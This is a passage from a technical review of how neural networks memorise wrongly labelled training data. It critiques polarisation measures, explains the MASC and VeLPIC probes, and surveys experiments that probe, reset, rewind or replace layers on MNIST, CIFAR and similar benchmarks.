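The layer average gives every node-class pair equal weight, whether the node is active for one example of the class or for thousands. Very small sample sets may be common in later layers, where the nodes Davel and colleagues studied were often active for almost none of a class's examples. A rise in polarisation with depth could therefore partly reflect shrinking sample sets.

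Subtracting the baseline would not fix the measure. At 20% corruption, a node whose sample set does not depend on corruption has a polarisation of 0.6. A node whose sample set is 40% corrupted has twice the expected share of corrupted samples, but its polarisation is only 0.2. A node whose sample set is 80% corrupted has four times the expected share, but its polarisation is 0.6, the same as the baseline.

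It would be better to compare how often the node is active for corrupted and for clean examples of the class. Suppose a class has 5,500 examples, of which 1,100 are corrupted. If a node is active for 72 of the corrupted examples and 8 of the 4,400 clean ones, its activation rates are 6.5% and 0.2%. The rate is much higher for corrupted examples, even though the node is active for less than 2% of the class. Shuffling the "corrupted" and "clean" tags within each class and recalculating the rates would show how much of the difference could arise by chance.

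The definition also leaves unclear whether "class" means the training label or the true class when the two differ. If it means the training label, the corrupted examples of class 3 are other digits labelled "3", and a node that recognises 3s would have a polarisation near 1 without fitting any noise. If it means the true class, the corrupted examples are real 3s with other labels, and a node has to detect something more specific to separate them from correctly labelled 3s.

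Even an untrained network might show high polarisation on corrupted inputs. Most of an MNIST picture is dark, and inverting it makes most of it light, so a first-layer node whose random weights are mostly negative would tend to be off for inverted pictures. Measuring polarisation before training would show how much of it the network learned.

### What the thesis adds

Theunissen's 2021 thesis repeats the polarisation results without a baseline. Theunissen interprets the low scores in early layers at 50% label corruption as a sign that these layers have the most difficulty separating true from false labels at that level. But a node that ignores corruption should also score lowest at 50%, so the same dip would be expected if early nodes did not distinguish true from false labels at any noise rate.

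A later chapter of the thesis partly recognises the problem. It describes the simple ratio of corrupted examples in a sample set as "generally uninformative", because the network learns to separate classes and not corrupted examples from clean ones. The replacement is

sensitivity(j) = Σ_k (C_{j,k} / S_j) × (C_{j,k} / C_k),

where C_{j,k} is the number of corrupted examples of class k that activate node j, S_j is the size of the node's whole sample set, and C_k is the number of corrupted examples in the class. The classes here are the labels after corruption.

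The second factor addresses the problem of small sets by keeping a node from scoring highly because of one or two examples, but the measure does not correct for the noise rate. With equal classes, a node that is active for a fraction r of all examples, regardless of corruption, scores p × r. At 25% corruption, a node that is always active scores 0.25, while a node that is active for a tenth of the corrupted examples and no others scores 0.1.

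Theunissen used the measure mainly to rank nodes within a network with three layers of 512 nodes, trained on MNIST with 25% of its labels wrong. As the network fitted the wrong labels, the incoming weights of the least sensitive nodes stayed close to their values from when the network generalised best, while those of most other nodes changed drastically. This fits the idea that some nodes preserve the signal. But a node that is rarely active also has low sensitivity, and its weights change little because few examples can update them. A fairer comparison would match nodes by how often they are active.

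### Which examples the network fits first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Theunissen and colleagues tested this by looking at each network at the point in its first 50 epochs when it did best on validation data. By then, networks trained with some wrong labels had fitted nearly all the clean examples and few of the corrupted ones.

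This result follows partly from the choice of moment. A network does best on clean validation images when it recognises the true classes, and if it recognises the true class of a mislabelled example, its prediction cannot match the training label.

The thesis has more direct evidence. Theunissen trained about 75 networks for each kind of corruption, with half the MNIST training images corrupted, and recorded the step after which each network never again misclassified a given example. The networks fitted structured inputs alongside clean examples, but fitted Gaussian inputs and wrong labels much later. So the order of fitting seems to depend less on whether an example is corrupted than on how much it resembles others with the same label. Rotated, inverted 1s, for example, still resemble each other, and their gradients reinforce one another.

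In the networks with wrong labels, many typical clean examples also appeared to be fitted late, because the networks fitted them early, began misclassifying them when they started to fit the wrong labels, and then had to fit them again. Test error rose at the same time as this misclassification. With Gaussian inputs, clean examples needed no significant refitting late in training. This difference is better evidence than polarisation that networks keep noisy inputs apart from real data, and it suggests that they cannot do the same with wrongly labelled examples.

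This order does not always hold. Liu and Lu found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly before clean ones in the first epochs, on modular arithmetic and on MNIST. They calculated each update from the whole training set, whereas Theunissen and colleagues used batches of 64. In *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, Krueger and colleagues reported that training takes longer to converge with random labels but is quicker with random inputs. The late fitting of Gaussian images may therefore depend on having clean images in the same training set.

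### Separate nodes or shared ones

Other studies suggest that a single node can carry both signal and noise. Liu and Lu's frequency-based method recovered the true rule from the strongest frequency in each node's weights, while the rest of those weights mostly reproduced the wrong labels. Sorting whole nodes into "signal" and "noise" therefore could not fully separate the two.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sums for almost all the mislabelled problems, although those sums weren't in its training data. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, mainly through small shifts in the activation patterns of existing nodes. In a second task, the model had to identify one person to name another, such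 as the mentor of Adam in "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". Erasing the information about the intermediate person also made the model less likely to give memorised wrong answers, even though memorising an answer doesn't require that step. These results show that a network can memorise without dedicated nodes, but they don't refute the account for image networks, because the architectures and tasks are different.

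Even a corrected version of polarisation would describe only when nodes are active. A node that responds mostly to corrupted examples might have almost no influence on the output, or other nodes might do the same thing. The network's output on the few clean examples in the node's sample set might also depend on it. Conversely, nodes that are each equally likely to be active on clean and corrupted examples could still distinguish a mislabelled picture through their combination or the sizes of their activations.

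Switching off the nodes that favour corrupted examples would directly test whether the network uses them to fit the wrong labels. If it does, the network should stop predicting those labels but stay accurate on clean images. The control should be to switch off equally active nodes chosen at random, since losing any large group of nodes may disrupt the network's fit to hard examples first.

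## Corrupted-label experiments on layers

Since a single node can carry both true and false labels, whole layers may be a better place to look for information about the true classes. A network that fits wrong labels loses accuracy on new examples. Training may have spoiled the representations in every layer, or only the read-out. Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted probes to the layers of such networks to find out which explanation is right.

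Alain and Bengio said that probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless" where very large models can fit random labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy apply this to probing any network that has memorised its labels. The original remark seems narrower, because it comes from a passage about layers with so many features that the probe itself overfits. Such overfitting mainly makes a probe's training accuracy unreliable, whereas the question here concerns its accuracy on new images with true labels.

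A layer's latent generalisation is the test accuracy on true labels that a probe obtains from it, whatever the network itself outputs.

### The Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier

Ketha and Ramaswamy's main probe is the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC). It describes each class by a subspace, a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. For one layer, it works as follows:

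1. Run the training images through the trained network and group the layer's representations by training label, including the wrong labels.
2. Add the negative of every representation to its group, which centres the group on the origin.
3. Apply principal component analysis to each group. This finds the direction in which the group varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
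4. Project a new image's representation x onto each class's subspace, that is, find the closest point in the subspace.
5. Measure the angle between x and each projection, and predict the class with the smallest angle.

No step adjusts the probe to reduce its errors on the training labels, which sets it apart from an ordinary linear probe.

Let p₁ᶜ, p₂ᶜ, … be the directions kept for class c, each of length 1. The angle θ_c between x and its projection satisfies

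cos θ_c = √(Σ_i (x · p_iᶜ)²) / ‖x‖.

The length ‖x‖ is the same for every class, so the smallest angle belongs to the class with the largest

score_c(x) = Σ_i (x · p_iᶜ)².

This score contains squares and products of activations, so MASC is a quadratic classifier and not a linear one.

Suppose a layer has two nodes, class 1 has the single direction (1, 0), and class 2 has (0, 1). For x = (2, 1), the scores are 4 and 1 and the angles are about 27 and 63 degrees, so MASC predicts class 1. It also predicts class 1 for (−2, 1), which has the same scores. The point halfway between them, (0, 1), has scores of 0 and 1, so MASC predicts class 2. No linear classifier could make these three predictions, because no straight line has the two outer points on one side and their midpoint on the other.

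### How much the probe recovers

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained four kinds of network:

- a fully connected network with hidden layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 nodes, on MNIST and CIFAR-10;
- a small convolutional network, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10;
- AlexNet, an older convolutional design with about 39 million weights here, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes;
- ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10.

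The experiments used no explicit regularisation such as dropout, and training continued until each network fitted at least 99% of its labels or reached 500 epochs. A few networks fell short of 99%, including the Fashion-MNIST network, which fitted only 92% of its labels at the 80% corruption rate.

The corruption rates are nominal, because a redrawn label can match the original. At a rate p with K classes, the expected share of changed labels is p − p/K. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 20% changes 18% of the labels on average, and a nominal rate of 80% changes 72%.

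The study's headline gains are relative increases in accuracy. The "189%" improvement for Fashion-MNIST is a rise from 25.6% to 73.9%, and the "45%" improvement for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is a rise from 3.4% to 5.0%. The table gives test accuracies (%) on true labels, averaged over three runs, with the MASC figures taken from the best layer.

| Network and data | Network, clean labels | Network / MASC, 20% corruption | Network / MASC, 80% corruption | MASC given true labels, 80% corruption |
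|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.9 | 87.4 / 96.9 | 32.1 / 83.4 | 95.8 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 56.4 | 48.6 / 53.4 | 19.7 / 32.4 | 48.4 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.2 | 87.5 / 96.1 | 28.3 / 85.2 | 96.1 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7 | 77.7 / 83.6 | 25.6 / 73.9 | 79.9 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.0 | 60.5 / 61.9 | 18.3 / 29.3 | 43.7 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 28.4 / 38.0 | 3.4 / 5.0 | 15.0 |
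| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 15.9 | 9.7 / 12.4 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 67.4 / 67.1 | 20.0 / 43.9 | 65.8 |

(The 34% quoted earlier for the first network at 80% corruption is from the study's text, and its table of averages gives 32.1%.)

MASC beat the network in every case but one, using the same corrupted labels. At 80% corruption, it was around 50 points more accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so a poor read-out must account for much of the accuracy these networks lost. The smallest gains deserve less weight because Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly favours MASC. This could account for a gain of 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet.

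The last column uses subspaces built from the true training labels, which the network never had. It shows how accurately the probe can classify from the same representations when it has the correct labels. On MNIST, the probe comes within about three points of a network trained on clean labels. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it reaches 43.7%, compared with 75.0% after clean training. At least as measured by MASC, this network's representations are also worse, so a poor read-out explains only part of the lost accuracy.

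MASC with true labels reached 95% accuracy on the last hidden layer of the fully connected MNIST network, even when the nominal corruption rate was 100% and the training labels carried no information. A simple classifier can identify the digits well from the pixels alone, so the result shows that training on random labels did not destroy this information, not that the network learned it.

### Why a probe fitted to wrong labels can be right

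A probe built from labels that are 72% wrong still gets 83% of new digits right because the random errors spread evenly over the classes. At a nominal corruption rate of 80%, a picture of a 3 keeps its label with probability 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 and gets each of the other nine labels with probability 0.08. If the classes are of equal size, pictures labelled "3" are therefore 28% real 3s and 8% each other digit, so real 3s are still the largest group.

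Suppose a layer represents a mislabelled 3 in the same way as any other 3. If μ_c is the average representation of true class c, then the average of the pictures *labelled* c is

m_c = (1 − p) μ_c + (p/K) Σ_k μ_k.

The sum over all classes is the same whichever c one looks at, so it cancels when two classes are compared:

m_c − m_d = (1 − p)(μ_c − μ_d).

Noise at a nominal 80% shrinks the differences between class averages to a fifth of their original size but leaves their directions unchanged. With several thousand pictures per class, differences of this size are still more than enough for a probe that works from averages. At 100% noise the differences vanish, and the true classes cannot be recovered from these labels.

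The same mixing applies to the squares and products used to compute MASC's principal components. Any probe that summarises a class, instead of fitting its members one by one, should therefore resist this kind of noise. Ketha and Ramaswamy's comparison of MASC with five other probes is consistent with that. The five were logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour probe with five neighbours, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis (which model each class as a bell-shaped cloud), and a probe that picks the class whose average is closest in angle. Accuracies were broadly similar and no probe was consistently best, though the class-average probe, which needs the least computation of the six, was generally the best of those they compared in detail on the convolutional networks.

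The calculation also holds for an untrained network, so MASC needs an untrained baseline like any other probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) compared the best layers of trained and untrained networks in their follow-up study, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. Training usually helped, but at 80% corruption MASC did better on the untrained versions of both fully connected networks and of AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet. One of these is the MNIST network with the 51-point gain over its own answers. That gain is real, but training at that corruption rate had made the layers less suited to this probe.

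### What happens to the mislabelled training images

To study the mislabelled training images, which the network had to memorise, Ketha and Ramaswamy relabelled the training set with the best layer's MASC predictions. The table shows how many of the wrong labels this corrected at 80% corruption. The last column shows how well the probe itself can memorise, which they measured by fitting MASC with corrupted labels to a network trained on clean ones. They report this as a relative gain, from which readers can calculate the approximate share of corrupted labels that the probe reproduced.

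| Network and data | Test accuracy of MASC (%) | Wrong training labels corrected (%) | Corrupted labels MASC reproduces from a clean-trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 83.4 | 7.8 | about 29 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 85.2 | 72.1 | about 35 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 66.2 | about 42 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 32.4 | 0.2 | about 100 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 5.5 | about 96 |

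A probe that recognised every true class and memorised nothing would agree with 28% of the corrupted labels, because that share is still correct. MASC's agreement is barely higher on the fully connected MNIST network trained with clean labels, so it can memorise almost nothing there. On the network trained with wrong labels, however, MASC corrected only 8% of the wrong labels. The representations must therefore contain the wrong labels. Even so, most new digits are closest to their true class at the same layer.

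In this network, training rearranged the layer around the wrong labels, but mainly for the images that had them, so neither explanation fits neatly. In the convolutional MNIST network, by contrast, most mislabelled images are still closest to their true class at the best layer, so the network must map them to their wrong labels somewhere else, presumably later. The low correction rates on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence, because MASC can reproduce almost any labels there, even from a network that was never trained on them.

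This difference affected the results when Ketha and Ramaswamy retrained each network for up to 30 epochs on the relabelled data. Accuracy rose for the networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in some cases considerably, but hardly at all for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, where relabelling had changed almost nothing. On Tiny ImageNet at 20% corruption, relabelling corrected 6% of the wrong labels but made 24% of the right ones wrong, which nearly doubled the number of errors, and accuracy fell. They also used a fifth of the test set, with its true labels, to choose the layer and decide when to stop, so the procedure does use some clean data.

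Du and colleagues probed transformers for the correct answers to mislabelled training examples. The probes recovered intermediate results for the correct answer, even when the model gave the memorised one almost perfectly. If the model had switched to a separate mechanism for memorised answers, the probes should have failed on those examples at every layer. The memorised answers appeared in higher layers, after the model had computed the correct results. This pattern is closer to that of the convolutional MNIST network than that of the fully connected one, though the tasks have little in common.

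### When the network and its layers part company

The follow-up study traces latent generalisation through training by applying MASC to copies of each network saved from before the first epoch onwards. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that the test accuracies of the network and MASC mostly rose together and peaked early. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell sharply as it fitted more wrong labels, while MASC's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less and levelled off higher.

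Latent generalisation is therefore mostly an ability the network keeps while it memorises, rather than one it develops during that time. Stopping training at peak accuracy would preserve much of the accuracy that the probe recovers. On MNIST at 80% corruption, the fully connected network peaked above 90%, compared with 83% for MASC at the end of training. This comparison slightly favours early stopping, because choosing the best moment to stop requires some true labels. On CIFAR-100, at corruption rates below 60%, MASC on at least one layer outperformed even the early-stopped network.

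### A linear probe

Later layers, and the read-out in particular, can use information most easily when it is linearly decodable. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore built a linear counterpart to MASC, the Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier (VeLPIC). It keeps only the first principal component of each class. A principal component has no natural sign, so VeLPIC reverses it if the class's average projection onto it is negative. With v_c as the resulting vector of length 1, the score is

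score_c(x) = x · v_c.

In the two-node example, VeLPIC gives (2, 1) scores of 2 for class 1 and 1 for class 2 and, like MASC, assigns it to class 1. It gives (−2, 1) scores of −2 and 1 and assigns it to class 2, whereas MASC assigns it to class 1.

VeLPIC was often more accurate than MASC, especially at high corruption rates, which Ketha and Ramaswamy found unexpected. The result is less surprising for layers that follow a ReLU. Activations there are never negative, so the first component of each class can be written without negative entries, and x · v_c is never negative either. Squaring non-negative numbers does not change their order, so in such a layer VeLPIC gives the same answers as MASC with one component per class, and the comparison is between one component and many.

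In the original study, Ketha and Ramaswamy often got higher accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by keeping 75%, 50% or 25% of the variance, or even a single component, than by keeping 99%. This may be because the largest components reflect what most images of a class share, while the small ones can capture the peculiarities of mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100, however, keeping 99% gave higher accuracy at the lower corruption rates.

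A standard logistic regression probe, fitted to the same corrupted labels for 20 epochs, did worse than both MASC and VeLPIC on many layers. In most networks, its accuracy on at least one or two layers declined along with the network's. At high corruption rates and late in training, VeLPIC almost always beat the logistic regression probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this is because logistic regression is optimised to reproduce the wrong labels, while the other two probes are not.

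The network's read-out is a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer. A logistic regression probe on that layer is trained to minimise the same loss on the same labels, so it will probably make the same mistakes.

### Replacing the read-out

A linear probe on the last hidden layer can also serve as the network's read-out. Ketha and Ramaswamy set the read-out weights for each class to that class's VeLPIC vector and set all the biases to zero. The score for class c is then x · v_c, so the edited network makes the same predictions as VeLPIC. They repeated the replacement on copies of the network saved throughout training.

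In most of the networks, changing only the read-out weights immediately and substantially raised test accuracy late in training, without further training. This is stronger evidence than a probe score alone, because the gain doesn't depend on an outside classifier that the network couldn't reproduce.

The edited networks also stopped reproducing the wrong labels. In several of them, accuracy on the corrupted training set was close to the fraction of correct labels, as expected if a network classifies its training images by their true class. If so, the main direction of each class in the last layer reflects the true class, and the memorised labels depend on smaller directions that VeLPIC does not use.

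The gain from replacing the read-out doesn't necessarily last. In another experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks for 40 epochs, replaced the read-out, and continued for 60 more epochs on the corrupted labels. Accuracy jumped and then, in many cases, declined, though usually not as far as without the replacement. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the gain at low and moderate corruption. The convolutional network on CIFAR-10 soon returned to roughly the accuracy it would have had without the replacement, and the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 ended up worse at 80% corruption than it would have without it. These are single runs, so the differences between networks may partly be chance.

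The idea of giving a trained network a more robust read-out is older. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, modelled each class in the last hidden layer as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre μ_c and a spread Σ common to all classes. For a class that makes up a share β_c of the data, this gives

score_c(x) = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log β_c,

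which is linear in x, so one could write it into the read-out's weights and biases just as with VeLPIC. To limit the influence of wrong labels, they estimated the centres and the spread from only the most tightly clustered images of each class, a little over half of them. Mislabelled images tend to lie outside the main cluster, so this selection removes many of them without anyone knowing which they are.

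The table gives test accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10. Here 60% noise means that 60% of the labels are actually wrong.

| Read-out | DenseNet, clean | DenseNet, 60% noise | ResNet-34, clean | ResNet-34, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own | 94.1 | 55.4 | 94.8 | 40.0 |
| Class clouds, all images | 94.2 | 60.1 | 94.8 | 42.8 |
| Class clouds, tightest half | 94.2 | 67.7 | 94.8 | 44.9 |
| The same, combined over several layers | 94.2 | 75.5 | 94.7 | 54.6 |

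These networks classify images much better than those of Ketha and Ramaswamy, which reached at most 80% on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, so latent generalisation is not limited to weakly trained networks. Replacing only the final read-out gained 12 points for DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier layers, but only 5 for ResNet-34. With clean labels, the new read-outs made no difference.

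Combining several layers added about another 10 points for ResNet-34. Lee and colleagues found that as label noise increased, the accuracy of this kind of classifier dropped steeply in the last hidden layer but was more stable in earlier blocks. They attribute the stability partly to the earlier blocks having fewer features, which makes the classifier's estimates more robust. Some of the difference between layers may therefore come from the method rather than from damage done by wrong labels.

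### The trouble with ResNet-18

ResNet-18, the most modern network in Ketha and Ramaswamy's studies, fits their account least well. At 20% corruption, MASC on the best layer was 0.3 points less accurate than the network. At 80% corruption, MASC was 24 points more accurate, but the best layers were very early ones, each with 16,384 features.

Ketha and Ramaswamy found that, at high corruption rates, MASC on these layers of the untrained network beat the best accuracy the trained network reached, even with early stopping. In the layer just before the first residual block, MASC's accuracy stayed roughly flat throughout training. So most of the 24 points reflect how well MASC separates CIFAR-10 classes in a large set of nearly random image features despite the label noise, rather than an ability the network learned from its data and then failed to use.

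VeLPIC did much worse than MASC in these early layers. This could mean that the information there is not linearly decodable, or only that VeLPIC is the wrong linear probe. In most of the networks, MASC also tended to do best in the layers with the most features, so differences in MASC accuracy between layers may partly reflect layer size.

Replacing the read-out could make ResNet-18 less accurate, especially at low corruption rates. No probe of its later layers generalised better than the network itself, so the last layer contained nothing that new weights could use to improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues' 5-point gain on ResNet-34 suggests that a better linear read-out can exist in a residual network, but the two studies differ in depth, training and type of noise. The evidence that wrong labels mainly harm the read-out is therefore considerably weaker for residual networks than for fully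 connected and plain convolutional ones.

### Wrong labels that do spoil the representations

Most of these experiments use random errors, which have no pattern for a network to learn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, also used wrong labels that follow a rule. They measured a layer by fitting a linear model to its representations, using clean labels for 10% of the data, and testing that model on new examples.

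In one task, CIFAR-Easy, each CIFAR-10 picture has a single pink pixel whose position is the true label. A wrong label is the picture's ordinary class, such as "cat". A convolutional network is good at recognising cats, so it can learn these wrong labels as a rule instead of memorising them. The table shows test accuracies (%) for networks trained with DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious labels as missing.

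| Share of labels replaced by the ordinary class | Convolutional: network / linear probe | Fully connected: network / linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| 75% | 10.5 / 15.0 | 45.6 / 100.0 |
| 90% | 10.1 / 10.7 | 14.2 / 98.7 |

With 75% of the labels corrupted, both networks do badly on the true task. A linear probe can still recover the pixel's position perfectly from the fully connected network. In the convolutional network, even a probe trained on clean labels does little better than guessing, so the information is either gone or no longer linearly decodable. Wrong labels can therefore damage a representation, but whether they do depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

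Li and colleagues found the same with networks that take graphs as input. The true label was the largest feature value at any node, and the false label was the largest number of connections of any node. For two designs suited to the true task, the linear probe cut test error by factors of about 10 and 1,000. For a third, whose structure suited counting connections, it barely helped. They also proved a limited version of the general claim. If the true and false labels both depend on the same intermediate features, and the true ones depend on them linearly, a well-suited network trained on the noisy labels keeps representations that predict the true ones.

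A fixed swap of classes is close to that situation. Li and colleagues changed 80% of CIFAR-100 labels to the next class in the list and trained an 18-layer residual network with DivideMix. The network classified only 0.2% of test images correctly, but the probe classified 76.1% correctly. The network had learned to tell the classes apart but mostly gave them the wrong names. The probe needed clean labels because the corrupted ones could not show which set of names was right.

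On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the fully connected network sometimes did better than its probe. With 20% uniform noise, a network trained with DivideMix scored 62.2%, while its probe scored 38.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the representations of poorly suited networks are more corrupted. The probe also had only a tenth as many labels as the network, which may account for some of the difference.

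Several studies locate the damage from corrupted labels in the later layers. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, probed fully connected MNIST networks for simple properties of a digit's shape, such as its area, instead of its class. A linear probe on the first of six hidden layers predicted area equally well however many labels were wrong. The deeper the layer, the more corruption reduced the probe's accuracy. However, a network might discard a digit's area without losing information about the digit's class.

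*DNN or k-NN* reports that when networks fail to generalise, they memorise only in their last layers. In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta et al. (2026) joined early layers from one network to later layers from another. When the early layers came from a network trained on noisy labels and the later layers from one trained on clean labels, the combined network could not memorise the training labels perfectly. They take this as a sign that the later layers dominate. The result held for a small convolutional network and three residual networks. But layers that have never had to fit wrong labels would hardly be expected to reproduce them, so the result shows that later layers take part in memorisation but doesn't rule out that early layers do too. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*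 also finds memorisation mostly in the deeper layers and predicts that rewinding the last few would restore generalisation.

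## Experiments that reset, remove or retrain parts of a network

A probe may read information that the network does not use, so probes cannot test the prediction that rewinding the last few layers would restore generalisation. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing a layer and observing how the network's outputs change.

If resetting a layer leaves the answers unchanged, the network does not need that layer's trained weights, at least while the other layers stay as they are. Worse answers are harder to interpret, because the layer may have held the information in question, or the reset may only have given later layers inputs they can't use. Measuring accuracy separately on correctly labelled training examples, mislabelled training examples and test examples helps to distinguish these cases. If the network stops reproducing the wrong labels but does as well as before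 on the other examples, it has lost what it memorised. A drop in accuracy on all three means the reset has damaged the network more generally.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset single layers in two ways, without retraining. Re-initialisation returns a layer's weights to the random values they had before training. Re-randomisation replaces them with new random values from the same distribution. They called a layer "ambient" if resetting it hardly changed test error and "critical" if test error rose sharply.

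In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Re-initialising the first layer also greatly reduced accuracy, but re-initialising any later layer had very little effect. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated the experiment on 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 nodes and an average test accuracy of 96.8%. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

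| Layer | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| Hidden 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| Hidden 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| Hidden 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| Hidden 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| Output | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Both kinds of reset erase everything a layer learned, so the difference between the columns must come from the rest of the network. During training, the other layers adapted to the layer's original random weights, so they can still use what those weights produce. New random weights produce different outputs, which the other layers did not learn to use. In these networks, then, the network needs an ambient layer but can do without the layer's changes during training.

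Accuracy also doesn't capture the full effect. Re-initialising the fourth hidden layer changed only about 3% of the predictions but raised the average loss by 0.32, so the network mostly chose the same classes with quite different probabilities.

The pattern varies with the network and the task. Zhang and colleagues found that the later layers of fully connected networks became more robust to re-initialisation as the networks got wider, though less so on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The critical layers were near the input in VGG networks but spread throughout residual networks, where many of the remaining blocks survived even re-randomisation, possibly because the skip connections carry most of the signal. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports that larger speech-recognition models had more ambient layers. Mason-Williams and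 colleagues found that re-randomising a layer of the language model GPT-2 often had a negligible effect on performance.

Critical layers are hard to identify from their weights. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relationship between how critical a layer is and how far its weights moved during training. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a popular statistic describing how strength is distributed across a weight matrix's directions did not distinguish critical layers from ambient ones.

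Layers that are ambient when re-initialised one at a time usually stop being ambient when several are re-initialised at once. When Zhang and colleagues re-initialised every layer above the first in a fully connected MNIST network, accuracy collapsed. Re-initialising every other layer, about half of them, reduced accuracy much less. They also trained residual networks with most of the blocks either frozen at their initial values or removed. The table gives test error (%).

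| Network and data | Normal | One block re-initialised (average) | Blocks frozen throughout training | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |

A network did almost as well on CIFAR-10 with those blocks untrained as with them trained, but training them mattered a good deal on ImageNet, which is a harder task.

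Zhang and colleagues suggest that ambient layers reduce the effective number of weights, which would tighten theoretical limits on the generalisation gap that are based on the number of weights. They acknowledge that such limits are usually too loose to be meaningful for deep networks. The argument also requires resetting all the ambient weights at once, and the experiments that reset layers jointly show that this often fails. Their results identify which layers must be trained for a network to classify well. Finding the layers responsible for overfitting requires networks known to have memorised something.

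### Undoing memorisation in the later layers

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained networks and then rewound them. Their main example is VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs with some of the labels randomly permuted and without regularisation.

They first measured how easily flat boundaries could separate each class's cloud of points from the others at each layer. When test accuracy peaked, mislabelled images grouped by their *true* classes became easier to separate with depth, even though the network was being trained to give them other labels. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but the later layers had tangled the true classes together again and separated the images by their wrong labels instead.

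If the later layers undid the earlier progress, returning one of them to its earlier weights should improve test accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues rewound one layer of the fully trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch and measured test accuracy without retraining. Rewinding the last convolutional layer gave more than 90% of the best test accuracy achieved with early stopping. Rewinding the early layers did not help.

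This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone, because changing one layer recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the final layers can't have been the whole problem. Three linear layers follow the last convolutional layer, and Stephenson and colleagues left them as they were after memorisation, yet those layers could still classify new images well when they received the older features.

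Wang and Yang (2022), in *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance*, reset layers to their starting values in fully connected networks with five layers. They varied the width of the networks and the share of shuffled labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained each network for 10,000 epochs. For any measure M, they define a layer's contribution as

contribution = M(network with the layer re-initialised) − M(trained network).

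If M is the loss, a positive contribution means that training the layer helped. If resetting the fifth layer lowers the test loss from 1.2 to 0.9, that layer's contribution is −0.3, so training it hurt.

In networks with enough capacity, the deeper layers did little to reduce the training loss when few labels were wrong, but did more as the share of wrong labels grew. The early layers generally reduced the test loss too, but the deeper layers usually increased it. The deeper layers also tended to increase the loss on mislabelled training images when Wang and Yang measured it against the true labels. They conclude that deeper layers mostly capture noise, and recommend re-initialising the last few layers after training to remedy overfitting.

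There is good evidence that the deeper layers of these networks mainly fit the training set, but a lower test loss does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose a network classifies 80% of test images correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.999, and gives the true class a probability of only 0.0001 on the rest. Its average loss is 1.84. If a reset makes it less confident, changing these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64 with the same accuracy. Networks trained for 10,000 epochs are likely to be overconfident, so reduced confidence could account for some of the improvement. Wang and Yang tested only fully connected networks and leave open whether convolutional ones behave the same way.

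### Memorisation spread over many layers

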